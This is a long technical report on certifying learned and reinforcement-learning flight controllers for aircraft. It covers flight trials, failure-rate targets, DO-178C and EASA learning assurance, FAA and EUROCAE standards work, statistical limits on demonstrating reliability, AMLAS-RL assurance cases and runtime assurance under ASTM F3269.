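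In 2025, Saab and the defence company Helsing reported three flights of an AI agent on a Gripen E fighter, also with a safety pilot aboard. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, has taken the same approach with a satellite, training a neural network by reinforcement learning and testing it on the ground before using it in orbit. The 2026 canyon flights are a partial exception, because the drone's learner trained in the air but only imitated its backup controller.

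These flights show that policies trained in simulation can control real vehicles, including fast and agile ones. They provide little evidence about safe exploration, because the dangerous mistakes happened in simulation before take-off.

### What the flight record leaves out

The 21 Citation trials involved little flying. If each lasted 100 seconds, about as long as the longest ones Konatala and colleagues plot, they would total 35 minutes. All 11 trials with continuous learning met the specification, but a controller that failed 24 per cent of the time would still succeed in every trial in about one of every twenty sets of 11. This calculation assumes that the trials were independent and equally difficult.

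The teams also chose the test conditions. The Citation flew at 91 to 106 metres per second and between 2,000 and 3,650 metres, with commands chosen to keep it within its allotted airspace. No pilot gave commands to the controller, and the tests avoided flight near stall. A controller might perform well throughout that range and still fail in the conditions that cause accidents.

Safety pilots and engineers make the tests possible, but the absence of a crash doesn't show that a policy is safe, because someone may have interrupted the trial by disengaging the controller in time. The Citation papers explain the failed trials but don't report the number of takeovers. A better record would include that number, the aircraft's state at each takeover and how much time remained to recover.

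Failures may also go unpublished. If ten teams each flew a controller with an even chance of working, and only the successful teams published, readers would see about five successes and no failures. Konatala and colleagues list all five of their failed trials, so other engineers can learn from the reversed elevator estimate and the premature freezing. Military programmes can disclose less. For example, DARPA did not say which aircraft had won when it announced the X-62A dogfights.

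## What do aviation rules require of a learned controller?

The Citation's learning controller flew on a research aircraft, and people aboard could switch it off. A manufacturer that wants to put a learned controller on a passenger aircraft must show a certifying authority that the design is safe. That authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Their rules developed around software that people write line by line.

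### From a hazard to a probability

Engineers begin by listing the ways each function of the aircraft could fail. They classify each failure by its effect, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
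| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants, or a crew close to its limits | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, heavier workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or slightly more work | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

Rule 25.1309 for large aeroplanes, which has the same number in US and European regulations, requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from the accompanying guidance and rests on a rough calculation. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. If that rate is divided equally among 100 possible catastrophic failures, each can occur once per billion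 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, any particular catastrophic failure would then be expected about once in 330 years.

The failure class depends on what the controller can do. A learned altitude controller that can move the elevator through its full range could dive the aircraft into the ground, so its worst failure is catastrophic. If a separate limiter held the elevator to half a degree either way, the same network's worst failure might be only minor.

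### From a probability to an assurance level

Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random. A software error is present from the first flight and appears whenever the inputs trigger it, and the authorities accept no method for assigning it a failure rate. They assess the rigour of the development process instead, and the assurance level sets how much rigour they expect. Level A requires the most demanding process, but reaching it does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

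Engineers assign the levels by following ARP4754B, a recommended practice for developing aircraft systems. They divide the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system, and then for each item of software or hardware. An item normally takes the level of the worst failure it can cause. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent items both fail, one of them can be as low as level C, provided the other stays at level A. A learned controller might therefore qualify for level C if a level A monitor and backup protect against its failures, an arrangement known as runtime assurance. The controller would have to be independent of the monitor and backup, which can be hard to achieve because a single fault, such as a jammed elevator, can defeat both the controller and the backup.

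Software follows DO-178C, which has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement. They also examine how the software behaves with failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

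Suppose one requirement is that the controller must not raise the nose when the aircraft is slow. A programmer might write: if airspeed is below 60 m/s and the command is nose-up, set the command to zero. A reviewer can point to the line that meets the requirement. The testers then measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code their tests have exercised:

- At level C, the tests must run every statement. One test, slow with a nose-up command, is enough here.
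- At level B, each decision must also go both ways, which takes a second test.
- At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes three tests: slow and nose-up, slow and nose-down, and fast and nose-up.

Coverage is mainly a way of finding code that should not be there. If all the requirements-based tests have passed but some lines have never run, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or someone has added behaviour that nobody asked for.

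### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A neural network that chooses the elevator movement from twelve state variables, using two hidden layers of 64 units, has 5,057 adjustable parameters. No single parameter prevents a nose-up command in slow flight, because nearly all of them affect nearly every command. Training the network again from a different random start would give different values and perhaps much the same behaviour. Developers therefore can't trace a requirement to any part of the code more specific than the whole network.

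Structural coverage also stops being informative. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage without showing how the network will respond to any other input.

This weakens the third link, the evidence that no unintended behaviour remains. Coverage analysis can find an unwanted function in ordinary software because the function has its own lines of code, but in a network it may be only a response to a certain region of inputs. The same 5,057 numbers might make the controller follow the rule in level flight but raise the nose when the aircraft is slow and banked at 35 degrees, because training contained few such moments.

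These difficulties arise because engineers do not know a network's output for inputs they have not tried, and a small change in input can sometimes change the output a great deal. People in the field often blame randomness instead. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European standards group on artificial intelligence, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Bezzecchi and colleagues reply that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. They are right about a frozen network, which always gives the same output for the same input.

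### Learning assurance

EASA examines how the network learned, since nobody can review its logic line by line. It uses the term *learning assurance* for planned activities that show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting network must meet its requirements, tolerate disturbances and perform well on inputs that were not in its training data.

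Conventional development follows a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the *machine learning constituent*, which is the network together with the processing of its inputs and outputs, and state the conditions in which it has to work.
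2. They collect data, check that the data are accurate, complete and representative, and keep some aside for testing.
3. They train the network and record how they produced each version, so that an auditor can reconstruct it.
4. They test the trained network on the independent data, disturb its inputs, and estimate how much worse it could perform on new cases.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it. A network trained on a powerful machine may have to run with less precise arithmetic.
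6. They integrate it and verify the whole system against the original requirements. DO-178C still applies to the software that runs the network.

Several of these steps lack good methods. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues), a research project for EASA that ended in 2024, tested candidate methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and advising drones how to avoid collisions. The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tested methods could isolate any of these factors, and all the methods needed expert interpretation.

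For step 4, EASA wants a *generalisation bound*, a calculated limit on how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data. But some bounds calculated from the size of the network's weights correlate negatively with real performance, so a network with a better bound may perform worse.

### Stated conditions in place of traceability

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. For the altitude controller, it might cover speeds from 70 to 110 m/s, altitudes up to 4,000 metres, a range of centre-of-gravity positions, moderate turbulence and no ice. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's newest concept paper, reports that EASA treats these limits as a "proxy" for traceability. Although engineers cannot trace a command to a particular rule, they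 can say that the aircraft was within the declared conditions when the network issued it.

That works only if an onboard system or the crew can detect when the aircraft has left those conditions. Speed and altitude are easy to check, but ice and a shifted load are harder. In the simulated lander described earlier, the best detector never raised an alarm when the craft's response to one action changed. An ODD that excludes ice therefore needs an ice detector, or a crew that reliably notices ice and takes over.

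### How much the human hands over

EASA also sorts applications by the role they leave to people. These AI Levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, which depend on the harm a failure could do. EASA (2026) set them out in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators:

| AI Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting sensor records in the background |
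| 1 | Helps a person to perceive, analyse or decide | Suggesting a cruise altitude |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Holding altitude while a pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flying a drone that nobody is watching |

According to the blog post, Level 3 consists of 3A, where a person can step in remotely when the system raises an alert, and 3B, where nobody is involved.

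A learned elevator controller fits awkwardly into Level 2. The pilot is formally in charge throughout and can correct a slow drift away from 3,000 metres, but may have no time to react if the controller pushes the elevator hard near the ground. EASA warns more generally that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The same approach applies to explanations. Engineers and accident investigators need enough technical detail to trace a fault, and EASA also wants data recorded for this purpose. Pilots need timely information they can use. For an elevator controller, this is probably a warning that the controller is close to its limits, since no pilot could follow the reasons for 50 commands a second.

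### What EASA's documents cover

Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and applies to machine learning, including deep learning. EASA calls the paper's objectives usable but does not present them as definitive guidance. It can apply them to a particular aircraft through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the applicant will deal with an issue the existing rules do not settle.

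The paper concentrates on networks that learn offline from labelled examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying it will at first accept only applications with no level A or B items in their machine learning constituents. They report that EASA has also limited acceptance to offline supervised learning. A full-authority elevator controller trained by reinforcement learning meets neither condition.

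EASA is also writing rules for AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, amended the basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. In response, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. It expects them to maintain the present level of safety. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, which EASA wrote before it extended its guidance to reinforcement learning. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the comment period closed in March 2026 and EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

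Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3. EASA (2026) released it on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. According to the blog post, learning assurance in this issue covers the correctness and completeness of training data, "scenarios" or a knowledge base. For a learner that trains in a simulator, scenarios presumably take the place of a data set.

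According to the same post, Issue 03 could also lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall. This would never apply where failure is catastrophic, so a controller with full authority over the elevator would not qualify.

### Why reinforcement learning needs objectives of its own

Several of the objectives for supervised learning lose their footing when a controller learns by trial and error.

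In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, and the data change whenever the policy does, so an auditor can't inspect the full data set before training begins, as they could in supervised learning. Whether the data represent the operational design domain (ODD) depends on how the controller explores. For example, a controller that prefers predictable actions collects little data at steep bank angles. An auditor would therefore need to examine the exploration rule.

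Testers also have no set of correct outputs to check a learned flight controller against. The collision-avoidance network in the MLEAP project had to reproduce existing lookup tables, so testers could compare its output with the table entry for any input in the table. No such table exists for the correct elevator movements when an aircraft is 20 metres low in a gust, so testers can judge a movement only by the flight that follows, which depends on many later movements too.

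The reward specifies some of the behavior that written requirements would specify in other systems. The altitude controller's reward doesn't include stall speed, so a policy could earn a high total reward while violating the requirement not to raise the nose when the aircraft is slow. Someone therefore has to show that the reward agrees with the requirements, or check the requirements separately after training.

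The training environment also matters more for a reinforcement learner than for a supervised network. A supervised network's environment consists of computers and software libraries, and Issue 02 calls for their qualification only if applicants want credit for the training process. Reinforcement learning adds the flight simulator. If engineers train and test the controller in the same simulator, an error in its stall model affects both, so the tests will not reveal it.

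### Learned systems and learning systems

The FAA has chosen to work from individual projects before writing general guidance. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, distinguishes *learned* AI, which is frozen, from *learning* AI, which continues to adapt in operation. The FAA plans to approve learned systems first, starting with low-criticality functions.

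EASA also separates training, which takes place offline, from *inference*, the running of the finished model on the aircraft. It assesses a static model under configuration control, meaning everyone knows exactly which version is installed. If the developer changes the computer or software platform that runs the model, an analysis must establish which objectives the developer has to meet again.

A controller that learns in flight cannot satisfy this arrangement. The Citation controller updated its model of the aircraft 1,000 times a second, or 3.6 million times an hour, so nobody could review every version. An authority would have to approve the learning rule and be satisfied that every version it might produce is safe. Airlines could still benefit from experience in service if the manufacturer collected flight data, retrained the controller on the ground and submitted the new version for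 approval. The controller would then adapt over months, which is too slow to help a crew with a sudden failure such as a jammed elevator.

For the FAA's first worked example, Collins Aerospace proposed a deliberately modest level D function: a small neural network that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results. The FAA then agreed to a method of showing compliance and recorded it in an Issue Paper, the document it uses to settle novel questions case by case. The FAA did not relax the usual standards on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger system.

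Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify machine learning. The example supports this for level D, but at that level DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor a trace to individual lines of code. The example therefore does not cover two of the links that a network breaks, both of which a flight controller at level A would need. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a study that ran from 2021 to 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify applications such as autonomous flight control with confidence.

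In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six properties for which it expects requirements and evidence:

- how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data;
- how the model behaves inside and outside its ODD;
- the expected size of its errors;
- the statistical confidence in its output;
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

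These properties concern the finished model more than the process that produced it. That may suit reinforcement learning in one respect, because an engineer can measure a frozen policy's sensitivity without knowing how it explored. But the first property assumes that each input has an expected output, which reinforcement learning does not provide.

### The industry standard

The two authorities normally accept the same technical standards, so manufacturers don't have to certify everything twice. The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are writing a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. It would sit between ARP4754B and DO-178C and follow a W-shaped process like EASA's.

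SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA based on the standard's seventh draft, describes the scope of the standard's first issue. That issue covers supervised models that do not adapt after training, up to level C, on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic management. The committee excludes online learning to limit risk and leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue.

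A frozen network could barely fall within the level C limit if it was trained on labelled examples and had an independent level A monitor and backup.

The committee had planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. EUROCAE also listed a report on reinforcement learning and the standard's gaps in covering it, due on 30 June 2027. That report will only identify the gaps, so a standard that fills them will take longer.

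EASA worried that the draft would arrive too late to support its rulemaking, and the delay suggests the worry was justified. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on the development process when the evidence should concern the deployed model.

### What binds a manufacturer today

| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 25.1309 | Failures of systems on large aeroplanes | Binding: law in the US, and in Europe part of the requirements EASA sets for each aircraft type | Applies however the controller learned |
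| ARP4754B and DO-178C | Development of systems and software | Industry standards, not law | No method for learned behaviour |
| EU AI Act | AI in general, with changes to the basic aviation regulation | Binding law, carried into aviation through EASA's rules | No technical method |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning, AI Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance | Not fully addressed |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Adds more techniques and Level 3 | Proposed guidance, comments closed | Included |
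| NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed rules | Based on Issue 02 |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | Strategy for approving AI | Not a rule | Frozen models first |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Supervised, non-adaptive models up to level C | Draft | Left to Issue 2 |

The second row carries more weight than "not law" suggests. Both authorities accept DO-178C as a way of meeting their software requirements, and a manufacturer that chose another way would have to persuade them that it was as good. However, SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) states that its contents are recommendations and should not be read as regulatory requirements.

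A manufacturer can ask EASA for a Certification Review Item or the FAA for an Issue Paper without waiting for the drafts. For a frozen controller trained by reinforcement learning, the manufacturer would have to negotiate most of the certification method itself and probably start with a function that can do little harm. Neither authority's first planned approvals cover a controller that keeps learning in service.

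## Could evidence from safe exploration support certification?

A manufacturer negotiating how to certify a learned controller might offer the authority a training record showing that the controller explored for thousands of hours, favoured predictable actions throughout and never crashed. That record is mainly evidence about the exploration method. Every update produced a slightly different controller, so few of those hours tested the version the manufacturer wants to sell.

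If a team repeated the whole training 200 times from independent starts without a crash, it could claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1.5 per cent of such training runs would crash. An authority could use that figure when deciding whether to allow another flight test, but the figure does not measure how often the finished controller fails.

### How many hours without a failure?

To answer that, the manufacturer has to freeze the controller and count hours again. If the controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of n independent hours without a failure is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

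e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to the target rates for each class of failure. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure class | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
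| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

The Citation's 11 successful trials with continuous learning, at about 100 seconds each, would rule out only rates above 10 failures an hour, even if they had all tested the same controller. Confidence of 99 per cent takes more testing because the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives 4.61 million successful tests as enough to claim a failure probability of one in a million.

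In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered getting around this limit by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. For one program they studied, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years on average. Faster testing helps with systems that receive one input a day, but it helps less with flight control systems, which handle ten or more a second.

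Conventional flight software cannot pass this test either. According to Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, some engineers conclude that probabilities are useless for design faults and want better development practices instead. Others conclude that the authorities were right to certify software by its development process. Littlewood and Strigini reply that comparing two sets of practices requires asking which leaves the lower chance of an accident. Strigini (2025) still asks how a requirement of 10⁻⁹ becomes a claimed fact, while acknowledging that scheduled air transport is remarkably safe. It would therefore be unfair to demand 3 billion hours only of learned controllers. But conventional software comes with traceable requirements and reviewed code, and a learned controller needs a substitute for them.

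### Hours near familiar states

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test hours resemble service. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* represents inputs as balls in an urn, mixed in the proportions the software will meet in use, from which a tester draws at random. A controller that prefers predictable actions influences which inputs it meets, so its test inputs are not a random draw from that mix.

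Suppose the frozen controller flies 10,000 hours without a failure, all but one of them close to level flight because it steers away from everything else. The upper bound on its failure rate appears to be 3 in 10,000 hours. In service, however, gusts and traffic put the aircraft into steep banks 1 per cent of the time. One hour at steep bank without a failure is consistent with a rate of up to 3 failures an hour there. That would add up to 0.03 failures per hour of service, 100 times the apparent bound, and another 10,000 hours of level flight would not reduce this figure.

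Consecutive hours may also be similar, as in a week of calm weather. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) provides a way to check how much doubts about independence weaken the confidence gained from failure-free tests, but it does not make up for the missing hours at steep bank.

### AMLAS-RL: an argument built in stages

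When statistics alone cannot support a claim, engineers can build an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for doing this with supervised learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Their example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to deliver goods while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The work has six stages:

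1. **Scope.** Engineers set the safety requirements for the vehicle. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10 per cent of missions.
2. **Requirements for the learner.** The learner controls the whole vehicle, so these requirements carry over unchanged. The engineers note that the second and third pull against reaching the goal quickly.
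3. **Data.** There is no fixed data set to inspect, so the team writes a training plan and an internal test plan. An independent team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see.
4. **Learning.** The developers design the reward, train the controller and test it. The reward pays for progress toward the goal and deducts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.
5. **Verification.** The independent team runs its own tests, some of which start the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also builds a simplified probability model from 5,000 trials and checks the requirements against that.
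6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the controller inside the complete system and log the sequences of states that lead to errors.

| Result | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random trials | 250 trials near the obstacle | Model check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
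| Collided | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the team would have to return to stage 3, and the example never reaches deployment. This shows the value of the independent test plan, because the developers' own results had looked acceptable.

The numbers are less decisive than they look in the table. A success rate of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 57 to 63 per cent, and 57.6 per cent in 250 trials with a true rate of about 51 to 64 per cent. The second requirement applies to every mission, but the reported result is an average, and many missions can take more than 20 steps even when the average is 15.5. Two of the published formulas for the model check also swap arrival and collision, an error that a reviewer of a real assurance case would have to catch.

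AMLAS-RL treats exploration and the simulator as matters of data quality. The simulator has to reproduce real dynamics and cover the operating conditions, and the training plan has to encourage exploration and have the learner revisit states where appropriate. At this stage, engineers would need a strong justification for a controller that avoids unpredictable states. In the example, episodes run for up to 500 steps, twice the vehicle's energy supply, to widen exploration. The example is a weaker test of fidelity because the vehicle exists only in the simulator. Stage 6 covers monitoring, and its error log may lead engineers to add a shield that overrides unsafe actions.

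### Requirements that rise with the risk

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, propose a list of requirements instead of a process. They assign an application to one of four levels according to the harm it could do and how much authority it has. Each level adds requirements to those above it in the table. The levels are lettered like the existing assurance levels, but the scheme is a research proposal that no aviation authority has adopted.

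| Level | Training environment | Safeguards | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, minor | Applicant declares it a fair representation | None listed | Applicant declares that existing functions still work |
| C, major | Shown to be similar to real operations | None listed | Extensive robustness tests |
| B, hazardous | Main uncertainties identified and tested | Against rare events and unexpected aircraft performance | Retraining needs new certification |
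| A, catastrophic | Real but safe operations, or a high-fidelity simulator, with all ranges of uncertainty tested | Also predict hazards and detect untested states and actions | Any change needs new certification |

Level A also requires training with real data from the aircraft that the controller will fly. Safe exploration has a clear purpose here, because a team has to collect those data in flight without losing the aircraft.

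At levels B and A, a neural-network controller may act only in state-action combinations that the applicant has already tested. Airspeed and pitch vary continuously, so an aircraft almost never returns to exactly the same state, and someone has to decide how close to a tested state is close enough. PI-SRL requires the same decision, which is difficult near a stall in both cases. The applicant must also show that the controller never passes through a temporary bad state on the way to a good one. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that forbidding such states restricts exploration and may produce a worse policy.

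### Explore in simulation, then freeze

The most conventional approach is to train the controller in a simulator, freeze it, and certify the result. Simulation makes the 3 billion hours less impractical than they were for Butler and Finelli, since 10,000 processors each running 1,000 times faster than real time would finish in under two weeks.

The resulting bound would apply to the simulated aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether each result was correct. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator omits some effect that would make the controller crash once in 100,000 hours. That possibility alone gives an expected failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target, and running more simulated hours cannot reduce it.

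The simulator therefore needs its own argument. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, are building one for a simulation of UK airspace that trains air traffic control agents. They separate *accuracy*, how closely the output matches real data, from *fidelity*, which includes whether the simulation contains everything relevant in enough detail. A flight simulator could match every recorded pitch response to within 1 per cent and still have no model of ice. Keane and colleagues have set out what evidence they would need to show that their simulator is good enough, but they do not yet claim that it is.

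TD error could help in two ways. An engineer could compare the errors for the same manoeuvre in the simulator and in flight. A large gap would show where to look for a modelling fault, though comparing the measured pitch rates would be more direct. The engineer could also use TD-controllability, C, to choose test cases. Imrie and colleagues' verification team started near the obstacle, which was an obvious choice. A map of C might reveal less obvious places to test, such as a particular combination of bank and airspeed. The team should also test states with low predicted values, because a crash that the controller predicts perfectly has no TD error.

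Finding a weak spot shows that a system can fail, but not how often it will. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of a ground-proximity warning that comes too late at one combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. The failure rate depends on how often aircraft meet that combination. If 40 of 1,000 tests in a weak spot fail and 1 flight in 1,000 enters it, the spot accounts for about 4 failures in 100,000 flights. Both the test failure rate and the rate of entry need confidence limits, and the estimate leaves out any weak spots that nobody found.

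Cautious exploration also has little value in this design, because an agent that takes risks and often crashes in simulation will produce a more useful record of where the dangers are.

### Learn under a trusted monitor

The second design puts the learner inside runtime assurance, where a trusted monitor hands control to a trusted backup near the limits. The standards organisation ASTM sets out requirements for this in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which it wrote mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The standard calls the untrusted part the *complex function*. In its first worked example, a system that prevents collisions with the ground, the complex function is the human pilot.

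ASTM asks the designer to build four trusted parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and at least one recovery function. The designer must then

- develop these parts to the assurance level that the safety assessment sets;
- define the limits that keep the aircraft safe, and a threshold inside them at which the monitor acts;
- account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery;
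- detect and handle failures of the trusted parts themselves;
- work out where the protection applies, and use the system only there.

The last item is the most demanding. The system is protected only where at least one monitor can detect a problem and at least one recovery function can correct it. If the monitor works from 60 to 110 m/s and the pull-up works from 70 to 120 m/s, the system is covered from 70 to 110 m/s, and the standard gives no assurance outside that range.

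Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, several of the draft's contributors, add in their paper *ASTM F3269* that the trusted parts need the same assurance level as the function they limit, so a full-authority elevator controller needs protection assured to level A. They also report that earlier work on light-aircraft autopilots found that an applicant could claim partial credit for assurance work already done on the complex function, instead of having to treat it as a complete black box.

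A record of cautious behaviour could help most when a monitor and backup guard the learner. Suppose the learner outputs a dangerous command once every 100 hours. To keep catastrophes below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor and backup together may fail on at most one in 10 million of these commands. If the learner output one only every 10,000 hours, the monitor and backup could fail on one in 100,000. A team could support the lower rate with about 30,000 hours without a dangerous command, provided those hours resemble service. This evidence would strengthen the case for certification, but the required assurance level would stay the same. The calculation assumes that nothing causes both a dangerous command and a failed recovery.

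The team would have to count the requests directly, because C does not measure them. C could serve as an extra alarm that triggers a handover earlier than necessary. It could not define the protected region, because it comes from the learner and ASTM forbids the trusted parts to rely directly on untrusted data. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) suggests a suitably modest role. It computes confidence in a learned component during operation and uses the result alongside design-time evidence. *GURU* (2026) notes that uncertainty estimates deteriorate when conditions change, so even that confidence needs an independent check.

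### Keep learning in service

The third design lets the controller keep changing after approval. Ribeiro and colleagues argue against this because retraining may rearrange the whole network instead of adding to it. They therefore regard a retrained network as a new model, and at level A any change requires a new certification. The 3/n rule supports their view. If a controller completes 300,000 hours without failure and then changes, the bound of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour applies only to the earlier version, unless someone shows that the change did no harm.

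The opposing case is that the safety evidence need not concern the learner at all. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety. ASTM says one benefit of its approach is that the complex function can be upgraded after certification with little change to the approval. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an example, contributed by an FAA software specialist, of an autopilot that learns in flight inside runtime assurance, with the pilot as a second backup. The example illustrates the standard and is not FAA policy.

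The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If the monitor and backup can handle every command the learner might give, the applicant can change the learner freely. The learner's exploration record is then irrelevant, because the safety argument would hold even for random commands. But if the applicant has used a low rate of dangerous requests to justify a weaker monitor, every change to the learner puts that rate in doubt, and the applicant needs further evidence to keep relying on it.

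In service, the system could monitor TD error to detect when its predictions are getting worse, then stop learning or hand over control. But TD error can fall while the controller's decisions get worse, so it could not show that a new version is as safe as the last.

### The elevator jams

If the elevator jams while the aircraft is descending at 20 m/s, 200 metres above its permitted floor, the evidence preserved by freezing the controller still describes an aircraft with a working elevator. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning assumes constant performance from the system it controls, so they require safeguards that detect when that changes and, at level A, limit the learner's control. The frozen controller therefore also needs a monitor and a backup, unless its approval covered jams.

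The monitored learner does no better if its recovery is a pull-up with the same elevator. In ASTM's terms, the jam has taken the aircraft out of the region where a recovery exists. There is also too little time to learn a new response, because the aircraft will reach the floor in 10 seconds and the Citation's controller needed at least 20 seconds to identify a model.

A designer who foresaw the jam could add a second recovery that uses engine thrust and the trim of the whole tailplane. If that can slow the descent by only 0.5 m/s each second, levelling off from 20 m/s takes 400 metres, compared with 100 using the elevator, and the aircraft has only 200. To survive a jam at any moment, the monitor would have to hand over control at 400 metres even when the elevator is working, and the learner would lose 300 metres of airspace in every such descent.

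With that margin, the aircraft survives whether its controller is frozen or still learning, so the monitor's supporters are right about this fault. But it survives because engineers anticipated the jam and built a backup for it. Learning could then make the rest of the flight smoother.

Unanticipated faults are the strongest reason to want a controller that adapts, but neither argument has evidence about them. The frozen controller has never been tested with such a fault, and nobody has shown that the monitor's recovery would work. A learning controller might still save the aircraft, but hours of careful exploration before the fault cannot show how likely that is.
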